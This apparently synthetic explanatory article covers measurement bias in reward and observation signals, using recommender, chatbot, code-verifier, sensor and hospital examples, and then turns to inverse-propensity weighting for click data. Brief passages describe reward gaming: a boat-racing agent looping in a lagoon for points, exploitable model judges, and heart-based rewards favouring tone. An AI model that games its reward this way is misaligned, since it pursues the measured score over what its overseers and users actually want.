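# Measurement bias in the reward and observation signals of deployed learning systems

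## What does it mean to measure a reward or an observation?

A learning system chooses actions, receives a score for each one, called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Video recommenders, chatbots and some heating controllers work this way. The reward is a measurement that stands in for something people care about, such as a viewer's satisfaction or a patient's health. The information the system acts on, called the observation, is also a measurement. Either can be wrong, and if the errors are biased, meaning they tend to fall in one direction, the system learns to produce more of whatever they favour.

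### The feedback loop

When a viewer opens a video app, its recommender receives an observation. This is whatever information its builders supply about the situation, such as past views, the time of day and the device. The recommender then acts by choosing a row of videos to show. The viewer clicks, watches or leaves, and software turns that behaviour into a single number, the reward. An update then changes the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to make choices with high rewards more likely. When the viewer returns the next day, the new observation includes any click from the day before.

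Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy's aim as making this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on up to some horizon. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a lurid video yields a reward of 1 tonight and 0 on the next two visits, because the viewer feels cheated, while a good documentary yields 0.5 on each of three visits. The lurid video's total is 1 whatever the value of γ. The documentary's total is higher with γ = 0.9 (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355) but lower with γ = 0.3 (0.695). Because viewers are unpredictable, the policy maximises the average of this sum over many possible histories.

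Deployed systems often use something simpler than full reinforcement learning. In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's engineers weight each past engagement by its estimated long-term value and then train a ranking model on the weighted data, which they find easier to deploy and maintain. The loop remains, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that the same concerns arise once a company uses any predictive model to pursue a goal and keeps updating it with new data. They also describe a chatbot this way, with the conversation so far as the observation, the reply as the action, and a user's thumbs-up as one source of reward.

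### True reward and measured reward

Most textbook treatments take the reward as given. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assumes that a reward number is available until its twelfth chapter. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the standard theory treats reward as a fixed part of the environment, outside the designer's control. His introductory example is a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise.

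A real thermostat relies on a thermometer, though. If a draught makes the thermometer read 3 degrees low, a learner that holds the reading at 70 will hold the room at 73. The measured reward, the number the system trains on, is then +1 at every step. The true reward, the value of the action for what the designers wanted, is 0 throughout because 73 is outside the band. The observation and the measured reward both depend on the same faulty reading, so nothing inside the loop shows the error.

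Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this split a formal shape. They write ṙ for the true reward and r̂ for the observed one, and link the two by a corruption function C that can differ from one state s to another:

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which raised its score even though it lost every race.

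They also proved that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and every corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it loses relative to the best possible policy) is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with true reward ṙ with a mirror world that has true reward 1 − ṙ and a corruption function that produces the same observed rewards. The agent receives identical data in both, and its true totals in the two worlds always add up to the number of steps, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

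Allowing every corruption is an extreme assumption. It leaves no connection between observed and true reward, which is why Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. Real click counts do have some connection to what viewers like, but the theorem is still useful because it shows that collecting more reward data of the same sort cannot close the gap by itself. Somebody also has to know something about how the observed reward is produced. This holds for language models too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, separates a response's true but unobserved utility from the score given by a reward model, which learns from human judgements.

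### From concept to number

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology and social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought their vocabulary into computing. A construct is the abstract thing one wants to measure. To operationalise it is to choose observable quantities and a rule, called the measurement model, that links them to the construct. A crude way to operationalise socioeconomic status is to assume that it equals income and that the income records contain no errors. Either assumption can fail without the other. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on evaluating generative AI, divides the measurement process into four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition, an instrument, and the numbers that the instrument produces.

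For a recommender, the concept to be measured is something like benefit to the viewer. Companies have to narrow this to a definition, and those that use the word "satisfaction" define it differently. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, defines satisfaction as the viewer's immediate experience of the current video. Netflix wants long-term satisfaction, which *GenRec* links to members returning and exploring more of the catalogue. A video that someone enjoys tonight but that makes them like the service less by next week does well under the Kuaishou definition and badly under the Netflix one. Both definitions also leave out reasons not to recommend a video that satisfies its viewer. In a 2021 post on how its recommendations work, YouTube concedes that a viewer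 may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it still does not want to recommend it.

Once a quantity is defined, it needs an instrument to measure it, and YouTube has changed its instrument more than once. It long relied on clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. The 2021 post describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, only to find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. Each click counted in the video's favour. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) notes that people also reply to things because they are angry and watch things because they are tempted.

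In 2012 YouTube brought in watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. The fall shows how much the choice mattered between two measures that were both supposed to track what people wanted to watch, though it doesn't prove that viewers were better off. Watch time also included time people didn't value, such as the late nights spent on random videos described in the 2021 post, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". That cut-off is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the word "valued". Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time remained important alongside the surveys.

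Even a sensible instrument can yield bad numbers if people apply it to the wrong cases or at the wrong time. Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", but only after seven seconds or half the playback, so someone who leaves a long video after three seconds never sees the question. It appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it, so Kuaishou gets under 100 answers per million views. Where YouTube lacks answers, it uses a model to predict what people would have said, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

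Observations can fail at this step too. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch found in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. The definition, monthly income, was clear enough, and the wage records could be correct to the penny. But the system counted income over a rolling month that began when the person submitted a claim. Two monthly wages of £1,000 that arrived on 30 March and 29 April could fall in the same window, count as £2,000 of monthly income, and cost the claimant money.

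Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it, without defining the concept first. This is tempting with a recommender because the click log already exists. Anyone who skips the definition still makes the choices that go into one, but those choices end up hidden in code and scoring rules, where few people outside the engineering team can argue with them.

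### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is how far a measurement captures the concept that its users have in mind. A spectacular failure of reliability appears in Jacobs and Wallach, who cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly moves that fast. (Sometimes the thing itself does change, which is why a disagreement between two readings calls for investigation before anyone blames the instrument.)

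Reliability without validity is harder to notice. Suppose YouTube shows two tennis videos 1,000 times a week each. Over four weeks, the fan in the bedroom gets 118, 121, 120 and 121 clicks, and the real match footage gets 61, 59, 60 and 60. The counts are steady, but suppose that only 20% of the people who clicked on the fan were satisfied, against 80% of those who clicked on the footage. That makes about 24 satisfied viewers a week for the fan and 48 for the footage. Ranking by clicks therefore puts the fan first even though the footage satisfies twice as many viewers, and another year of click data would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

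Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for it. The numbers should look plausible (face validity) and cover the whole concept (content validity). They should agree with other measures of the concept already shown to be sound (convergent validity), without tracking things that have little to do with it (discriminant validity). They should predict related facts that were not used to produce them (predictive validity) and support what people already know about the concept (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the numbers.

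Li and colleagues tested Kuaishou's questionnaire for convergent validity. Viewers who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged with that video less than with their average video, and viewers who answered "Satisfied" had engaged more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test relies on the same behavioural data that Li and colleagues call noisy and biased, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give a false sense of security. Perfect agreement would also have been a bad sign, because there would be no reason to run a survey that only repeated what clicks and watch time already showed.

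Predictive evidence might be more convincing, though there is less of it. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), multiple platforms reported that at least one of their survey-based models correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such correlation, and the results depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. Clear public evidence was lacking. Retention is also only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target outcome. People keep coming back to things they wish they could give up, and formal tests of a proxy require more than a correlation.

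Validity in one context does not reliably carry over to another, and Wallach and colleagues insist on checking it again whenever an instrument is moved. YouTube describes an example on its site, where it says that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment, but that for news and information it also relies on human evaluators to judge the quality of a video's claims.

### Random, systematic and differential error

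All of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

measured value = true value + error

Jacobs and Wallach introduce it with the example of a person's height. The average of many ruler readings approaches the true height only if the ruler's errors scatter evenly around zero. The table below uses invented numbers on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 100 for the same two tennis videos.

| Kind of error | Match footage (true value 60) | Fan in bedroom (true value 40) |
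|---|---|---|
| Random | 52, 67, 58, 63 (average 60) | 47, 31, 44, 38 (average 40) |
| Systematic, equal for both | 68 on average | 48 on average |
| Differential | 62 on average | 75 on average |

Random error averages to zero over many cases. It lowers reliability, but more data reduces its effect. If single readings typically miss by 10 points, the average of 100 independent readings typically misses by about 1. Everitt and colleagues note that most reinforcement-learning methods already allow for this kind of noise. With fewer than 100 survey answers per million views, however, collecting enough data may take a long time.

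Systematic error does not average out, which is why *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links it to validity and random error to reliability. A constant error can still be harmless. Adding 8 points to both videos leaves the footage 20 points ahead, so a policy that only compares the two will still choose correctly. The error matters when the number has to meet a fixed target, as with the thermostat, or when the policy can influence how many rewards it collects. The extra 8 points per video add up to 40 over a session of five videos and 80 over a session of ten, so maximising the sum favours longer sessions.

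Differential error varies with the group, the situation or the system's own action. In the table, a misleading thumbnail adds 35 points to the fan's video while the footage gains 2, which reverses their order. Subtracting the same average correction from both does not restore it. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, according to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite, but men do it more often and by more. Suppose men add 3 cm and women 1 cm. Subtracting 2 cm from everyone brings the average error in an evenly mixed group to zero, but leaves every man's recorded height 1 cm too high and every woman's 1 cm too low. For a learning system, the worst case is error that depends on the action, because the policy can change its actions.

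### Four questions about any measurement

Gilbert and colleagues ask designers four questions about measurement in Reward Reports, which are documents that designers keep updating while a system is in use. The first is how they measure the parts of the reward and the observations. A recommender might use a click log, a timer, a star rating, or a model's guess at a star rating. The second is whether the techniques are consistent across time and data sources. A minute of watching on a phone in 2012 may not mean the same thing as a minute on a television now. The third is under what conditions the measurements are valid. Watch time might be a valid measure for music but a misleading one for news. The fourth is what biases might arise during measurement. One possible source of bias is the viewers who left before Kuaishou's question appeared.

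## How do working systems obtain their rewards and observations?

Many rewards start as lines in a log. When a viewer leaves a video, the app records an account number, a video number, the time and the seconds played. Software then discards some of these lines, such as those from bots. It joins the rest to a record of what the policy chose and what it had observed at that moment, adds up events that belong together, and converts the result to a scale that suits the training method. Engineers call these steps a pipeline. Each step involves a choice, so two teams can train different policies from the same events.

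It is easy to join a reward to the wrong version of an observation. Suppose a recommender uses a profile listing 40 past views to pick a video at 20:00. By midnight the profile also lists that video. If the pipeline joins the reward to the midnight profile, the policy trains on an observation that shows the user watched the video, which is information it won't have when it makes a recommendation.

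### Clicks, seconds and purchases

Clicks are easy to log, but they are only informative where people have to click. Videos in full-screen feeds such as TikTok's play automatically, so *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction there. Push notifications still need a tap, but rewarding clicks alone leads to clickbait. *HGenPush* (2026), a system that recommends videos through notifications, therefore uses fixed rules to compute the reward from what people do in the app after the tap. This requires deciding how much of that later behaviour to credit to the notification.

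The way designers define a watch-time reward can reverse which video scores higher. If a viewer watches 30 seconds of a 300-second video and all of a 15-second clip, the longer video scores higher by seconds watched, but the clip scores higher by fraction watched. The logged events are the same under either definition.

| Reward | Long video | Short clip |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 30 | 15 |
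| Share completed | 10% | 100% |
| Rank in the viewer's own history (invented) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the reward is seconds watched, a long video tends to rank above a short clip, and a policy trained on that reward will tend towards longer videos because they leave room for longer watch times. Using the share of the video completed instead tends to rank the clip first and pushes the policy towards shorter videos.

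The third row follows a method that Kuaishou's engineers describe in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). They compare each view with the same person's past views of videos of similar length. A video of d seconds goes into a bucket:

bucket(d) = ⌊log_β(d + ε)⌋

The half-brackets mean "round down", β sets the width of the buckets, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents problems with very short videos. With β = 2, one bucket holds videos of 8 to 16 seconds and another holds videos of 256 to 512 seconds. The view's score is the share of past views in its bucket that lasted no longer than this one. Suppose the viewer's last ten long videos played for 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 14, 22, 60 and 180 seconds. Eight of those are at most 30 seconds, so the score is 0.8. The same person often lets short clips loop, and only six of the last ten stopped at or before 15 seconds, so the clip scores 0.6. This assumes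 that playing time includes repeats, which is another design choice.

Kuaishou then reduces each score to one of three values: +1 for the top quarter of scores in each training batch, −1 for any view that drew a "dislike", and 0 for everything else. About a quarter of the views therefore count as good regardless of how much viewers enjoyed the videos overall. Some of the bias toward longer videos also remains, because a 500-second video can accumulate more watch time than a 260-second video in the same bucket.

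In Kuaishou's live tests, the same reward formula gave quite different results depending on which views the system trained on. With views from the company's older recommender, the new reward raised watch time on the main app by 1.05% and cut comments by 4.98%. When the engineers added views that OneRec itself had generated, keeping the total number of samples about the same, watch time rose by 0.65% and comments by 6.39%.

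The first version of the system used a learned reward model, whose score *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) calls P-Score. In a later comparison, training with the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and likes by 6.6%. The playing-time reward raised them by 0.9% and 2.4%, but did slightly better on watch time. Longer stays in the app, which Kuaishou's team treats as a sign of a better experience, are weak evidence of one when the reward itself counts playing time.

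When the reward is a purchase, the system may have to match it to an advert tapped days earlier. Suppose someone taps an advert for shoes on Monday and buys a pair on the shop's website on Thursday. The shop reports the sale, and the advertising platform looks for an earlier tap by the same person. If the time between the tap and the sale is within a set period, called the attribution window, the advert gets the credit. Monday's tap gets a reward of 1 with a seven-day window, but 0 with a one-day window. If the buyer also tapped a second advert on Wednesday, the platform needs another rule, such as giving all the credit to the last tap or splitting it.

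The window for counting purchases also creates a delay. Until it closes, nobody can tell a person who won't buy from one who hasn't bought yet. Engineers can wait and train on week-old data, or record a 0 now and correct it if the person buys later.

### Ratings, hearts and comparisons

Anyone who trains a system on star ratings has to decide how to score them. Averaging treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. YouTube's cut-off for valued watchtime avoids that assumption but discards the difference between four and five stars. People also use the scale differently. If one viewer gives nearly everything five stars and another gives nearly everything three, subtracting each person's average makes a four from the first negative and a four from the second positive. This correction is sensible if the viewers differ only in how they use stars, but it erases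 a true difference if the first viewer actually enjoys more.

Chatbot users can react to replies with a thumb or a heart. OpenAI used thumbs data in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Meta has described a pipeline for hearts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to choose a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. They chose hearts over thumbs after comparing how each correlated with retention. A 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, so these figures don't show that better replies caused the return visits.

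Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not. The 0 covers annoyed readers, satisfied readers who didn't bother, and people who didn't know they could react by holding a finger on the screen. They built a set of a million examples with these labels. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of examples with hearts in this set from 0.1% to 10%, then trained a language model to predict the chance of a heart.

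This inflates the predicted probabilities. The odds of a heart are about 1 to 999 in live use but 1 to 9 in the training set, which is 111 times higher, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a live chance of about 0.9%. The score still works for choosing between replies because their order stays the same, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a real probability or added it to another reward without rescaling it.

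To train the chatbot, Han and colleagues had it write four replies to a prompt, scored them and used the best one for the update. They ran this alongside training for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A weight of 0.1 on the heart score raised live hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised them by 28% but reduced helpfulness more. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the live heart rate. However, Han and colleagues warn that on its own the score would mostly reward a positive tone.

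Companies also pay people to read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. This avoids the problem of what a star is worth, but training needs a score for each reply, and the raters have supplied only winners and losers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead for A gives 73%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Conversely, if 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, A's score should be about 1 point higher than B's.

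Most pairs of replies get only one or a few votes, so a reward model has to learn from many different pairs at once. It reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Training lowers the following quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

The update pushes the two scores strongly apart if the model assigned the actual winner a probability of only 10%, but barely moves them if it assigned 95%. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness model with this type of loss.

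The formula assumes that all replies can be scored on a single scale, so if A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real raters may not fit this pattern, for instance if some want brevity and others want detail. The formula also uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction and the zero point is arbitrary. A reply with a score of 2 isn't necessarily good, because it may only have been compared with very bad replies.

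### Tests, checkers and model judges

When software can check an answer, the reward doesn't require a user's reaction. A verifier is a program or model that checks the answer and returns a reward. For a maths problem, it can extract the final answer from the model's text and compare it with a stored one. Someone has to decide whether 0.5 matches 1/2 and whether a missing unit matters. If the verifier reads only the last line, a correct answer that follows from bad reasoning earns the full reward.

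Coding tasks need more preparation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a pipeline that starts with proposed changes to software projects, called pull requests, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The pipeline takes an accepted change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The model receives the old code and a description of the problem and writes its own fix, which passes or fails the tests. Before using a task, the team checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the original fix.

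That check shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one working version, but the tests may still not match the description. Qwen's team found descriptions that relied on private Slack conversations, and tests that required a typing error in the output. The team now has another model explore each task and judge whether the instructions are clear and the tests fit them, and removes tasks that fail.

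GitHub Copilot proposes edits while a developer types. Tests are not enough to evaluate these edits, because a correct edit can still be unwanted. Copilot's engineers first tried to pick training examples by applying rules to recorded editing sessions. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the selected examples did not improve the model because the rules let through weak edits and excluded useful ones. The engineers then used a language model as a judge.

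If the reference answer leaves the code unchanged, Copilot's model earns a reward of 1 for making no edit and 0 for making any. If the reference contains an edit but the model makes none, the judge decides whether making no edit was acceptable, with a pass mark of 0.5. If the model does make an edit, the judge scores it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a score of 0.8 or more becomes a reward of 1. Fixed rules can override the judge with a 0, for example when an edit stops working code from compiling. The team also tried raising the judge's score to the fourth power and moving the pass mark to 0.35. For a single score in steps of 0.1, the same edits pass, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41 and 0.7⁴ is about 0.24.

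The same judge also filters the training examples. This keeps the standard consistent, but any blind spot in the judge will affect both the examples and the rewards. Another filter uses eight attempts at each task to remove those the model gets right almost always or too rarely. The minimum success rate ranges from 20% to 50% depending on the type of data, so some of the hardest cases never contribute a reward.

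Cursor, a coding company that has also trained models on its users' responses, combines more ingredients. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct code, coding style and communication, with penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x combines the amount of text the model writes or reads from its tools with the number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the model loses 2 points for the first three units of effort, but only 0.3 for going from 96 to 99. Cursor wants the model to handle easy requests quickly and keep working on hard ones.

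Cursor's engineers also had to decide how to scale the total reward. They have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four attempts all work and earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with the last losing 0.02 for untidy style. The method turns these rewards into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If the last program were broken and earned 0 instead, the results would be the same. Cursor leaves out the division because it makes slight untidiness count as much as a broken program.

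### Sensors

In physical control, the reward can be much closer to what the operator wants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed commercial building. Every five minutes, sensors recorded temperatures, water flow and the state of the equipment. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

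The building managers cared about comfortable rooms and safe equipment as well as energy, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get them to quantify how bad it would be to break a limit. The reward therefore left out comfort and safety, which were handled as constraints instead, with 59 on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. A policy trained this way gets no extra reward for making a room more comfortable than the limits require.

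The observations took more work than the reward. The team kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. Early models predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions but not from the controller's actions, which made them useless for choosing an action. Dropping measurements sometimes made the overall predictions worse, but it improved predictions of what an action would do. When a sensor missed a reading, software filled short gaps with an earlier one, and the engineers had to set how old that reading could be.

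To produce a training target, the pipeline averaged power use over a future period, which was 15 minutes for most decisions. If the plant used 50, 52 and 48 kilowatt-hours in three successive five-minute steps, it used 150 kilowatt-hours in 15 minutes, an average of 600 kilowatts. The pipeline then rescaled this average using the mean and standard deviation of the training data.

One plant yields only about 300 samples a day. The old controller's records were about ten times as plentiful, but Luo and colleagues discarded them because that controller had followed fixed rules and hardly varied its actions. In the live tests, they alternated the old and new controllers daily, dropped data from the two hours after each switch, and compared periods with similar weather and demand. The new controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*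 describes this as evidence from two field experiments rather than from a broad and lasting rollout.

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons until 2021. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking to catch a different wind. Candido (2020) explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Loon observed the wind directly only at the balloon and in its wake. Elsewhere, it relied on weather forecasts, which were not always accurate.

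*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Loon combined wind forecasts with measurements. Software compared the forecast with the winds measured along the flight path, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process used the differences to estimate the forecast's error at other altitudes. If the forecast was 10 metres per second and the balloon measured 7, the estimate just above the balloon dropped by nearly 3, while the estimate several kilometres away hardly changed. The policy therefore received a measured wind at the balloon's position and corrected forecasts elsewhere.

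The usual performance measure is the share of time that a balloon spends within 50 km of a ground station. The Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator for this task, measures only horizontal distance. A balloon 49 km away counts as much as one directly overhead, and one 51 km away does not count. Time within 50 km is a proxy for the stable connection that people on the ground want, which Candido says improves as the balloon gets closer.

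Loon trained its controller on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, far more than real balloons could have supplied, and then tested it over the Pacific for 39 days, during which it flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total. It kept its balloons in range more often than Loon's older controller and used less power. The older controller headed quickly for the target and often overshot, while the learned one mostly drifted within range, as one might expect if getting closer earns no extra reward.

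Pasetsky and colleagues' planner improves a flight path through many small adjustments. A count that jumps from 1 to 0 at 50 km doesn't show which adjustments would help, so they replaced it with squared distance plus a penalty for a low battery. Although the planner did not optimise time within the 50 km circle directly, in simulation it spent 24% more time there than Loon's learned controller, or about 1.8 more hours a day.

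### Administrative records

Hospitals, courts and benefits offices keep records for their own work and don't time the entries to suit a learning algorithm. To train a treatment policy on hospital data, engineers usually divide each stay into equal time steps. Research on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, commonly uses four-hour steps.

Suppose a hypothetical patient's blood lactate, which is a warning sign when high, is 4.0 at 08:30. A nurse gives a drug at 09:00, and lactate falls to 2.0 by 11:30. The average for the step from 08:00 to 12:00 is 3.0. If the policy receives this average as its observation and the drug as the action, the observation already includes part of the drug's effect. Using the last value before the drug avoids this, but only if staff entered the times accurately. Shorter steps also help, but more of them will contain no measurements.

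Suppose nobody tests the patient's blood between 12:00 and 16:00. The pipeline can carry the last value, 2.0, forward, insert an average from other patients, or add a marker that the value is missing. Carrying the value forward assumes that nothing changed. The average may be far too high for someone who is recovering. The marker records that no doctor ordered a test, which may be informative, but a policy that relies on the marker depends on the hospital's testing habits.

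A system that recommends treatment for hospital patients might receive a reward of +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise, which requires linking patient records to death records. If the system makes a decision every four hours, a three-day stay involves 18 decisions that all share that one reward. Designers who want quicker feedback can reward a fall in lactate at each step, but then they are training on a proxy for survival.

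### Delay, volume, cost and closeness

| Source | Delay | Volume | Cost | Closeness to the target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | Seconds to minutes | Nearly every view | Very low | Often distant from benefit to the viewer |
| Purchases after adverts | Up to the length of the window | Few per thousand adverts shown | Low, apart from the join | Close to sales, but some buyers needed no advert |
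| Hearts and thumbs | Usually seconds | About 1 heart per 1,000 replies at Meta | Very low | A real user's reaction, often to tone |
| Paid comparisons | Days or weeks | As many as the budget allows | High, since someone reads both replies | Depends on how far raters resemble users |
| Tests and checkers | Seconds to minutes | Very large | Computing, plus building each task | Close to correctness, with style and usefulness left out |
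| Sensors | Five minutes in the cooling plants | About 300 a day per plant | Low once installed | Very close for energy, less so for comfort |
| Hospital outcomes | Weeks or months | One per patient | Low to collect, high to clean | Close, though a single result covers many decisions |

Energy use is unusual because it is both quick to measure and close to the goal. In other systems, designers tend to give up one for the other. Kuaishou's engineers chose playing time because it is their densest signal and correlates with time in the app and activity over the following week. Both are the company's measures of success, which viewers might not share. Han and colleagues found that slow outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from a single reply than hearts are, which is a practical reason to train on hearts.

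For code, *The Verification Horizon* also considers how well a reward holds up when a model is trained to maximise it. It rates tests as cheap and fairly robust but narrow, model judges as cheap and broader but easier to exploit, and expert review as broad and robust but too expensive for training at scale.

Many operators mix sources and must choose how much weight to give each. When Kuaishou combined its reward model with the playing-time reward, likes rose by 7.0% and saved videos by 9.7%, more than with either reward alone. Watch time rose by only 0.12%, the smallest gain of the three.

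## What goes wrong when some outcomes are never recorded?

At Meta, about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and Kuaishou's questionnaire misses viewers who leave a long video within seconds. Missing outcomes cause bias under selective recording, when the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome itself or on what the system did. A small sample chosen purely by chance would not have this bias. Selective recording affects police records, because officers record more of the crime that happens where they patrol, and Meta's review queue for scams, because reviewers judge only what reaches them.

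Suppose 600 of 1,000 replies are good, and the log captures 10% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It then holds 60 good replies and 20 bad ones, so 75% of the recorded replies are good, against 60% of all replies. Ten times as many users would produce the same 75%. The size of the gap follows from a short identity:

recorded average − true average = Cov(O, R) / P(O = 1)

Let R be the outcome, and let O be 1 if the outcome is recorded in the log and 0 if not. The covariance, Cov(O, R), measures how much the two vary together, and it is zero when recording is unrelated to the outcome. In the example, the covariance is 0.012 and 8% of replies are recorded, so the gap between the recorded average and the true average is 0.012 / 0.08 = 0.15. Because the covariance is divided by the share recorded, a weak link between recording and outcome produces a large gap when few outcomes are recorded.

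### Results that nobody saw

People click on what they see, and on a page of search results they mostly see the top. Suppose result A is first, where every user looks, and gets 100 clicks in 1,000 displays. Result B is further down, where only a quarter of users look, and gets 50 clicks in 1,000 displays. The raw click rates are 10% for A and 5% for B. But only about 250 users saw B, so its click rate among users who saw it is about 20%, twice A's.

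Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this into a training method. In their simplest model, a click needs two things to happen:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user clicks, having looked)

They call the probability of looking the propensity, p. The correction, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each click as 1/p clicks. To see why this works, let o be 1 if the user looks at a result and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the user would click on it after looking. The log contains the product o × r. On average o equals p, so

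average of (o × r) / p = (p × r) / p = r

and the position drops out. A's 100 clicks stay at 100, because p is 1. B's 50 clicks become 50 / 0.25 = 200, or 20% of displays. The method also avoids an awkward question. When nobody clicks on a result, it may be a bad result or an unseen one, and the formula never has to decide which, because only clicks enter the sum.

Weighting clicks by 1/p works only if p is above zero. If no user ever scrolls to rank 50, a perfect result there gets no clicks, and zero clicks multiplied by any weight is still zero. Small propensities are a less severe problem, but they make the estimates unstable. When p = 0.01, a single stray click counts as 100. Engineers often limit this by setting a floor on p, which is called clipping. Clipping makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the original bias. In the example, a floor of 0.5 would give B a corrected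 rate of 10%, the same as A. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, rankers without any correction did better than unclipped weighting on small data sets. With more clicks, the weighted ranker kept improving, while the uncorrected one did not.

The cleanest way to estimate the propensities is with a small experiment. On a live search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If an article gets 300 clicks per 1,000 displays at the top and 75 in fifth place, users look at the fifth position about a quarter as often. These ratios are enough because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. The smallest estimate in the experiment was about 0.12.

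They then trained one ranker with the weights and one without, and mixed their results into a single list to see which ranker's results drew more clicks. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is decent evidence that the correction helped, but it comes from one specialist search engine with a few thousand training clicks.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, made a much larger test possible by releasing data on more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts had also rated results for about 7,000 further queries on a scale from 0 to 4. The team behind the release found that four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring the bias. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) questions that comparison because a random ordering scored higher than every model in it and more than a fifth of the documents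 were placeholders with no useful content.

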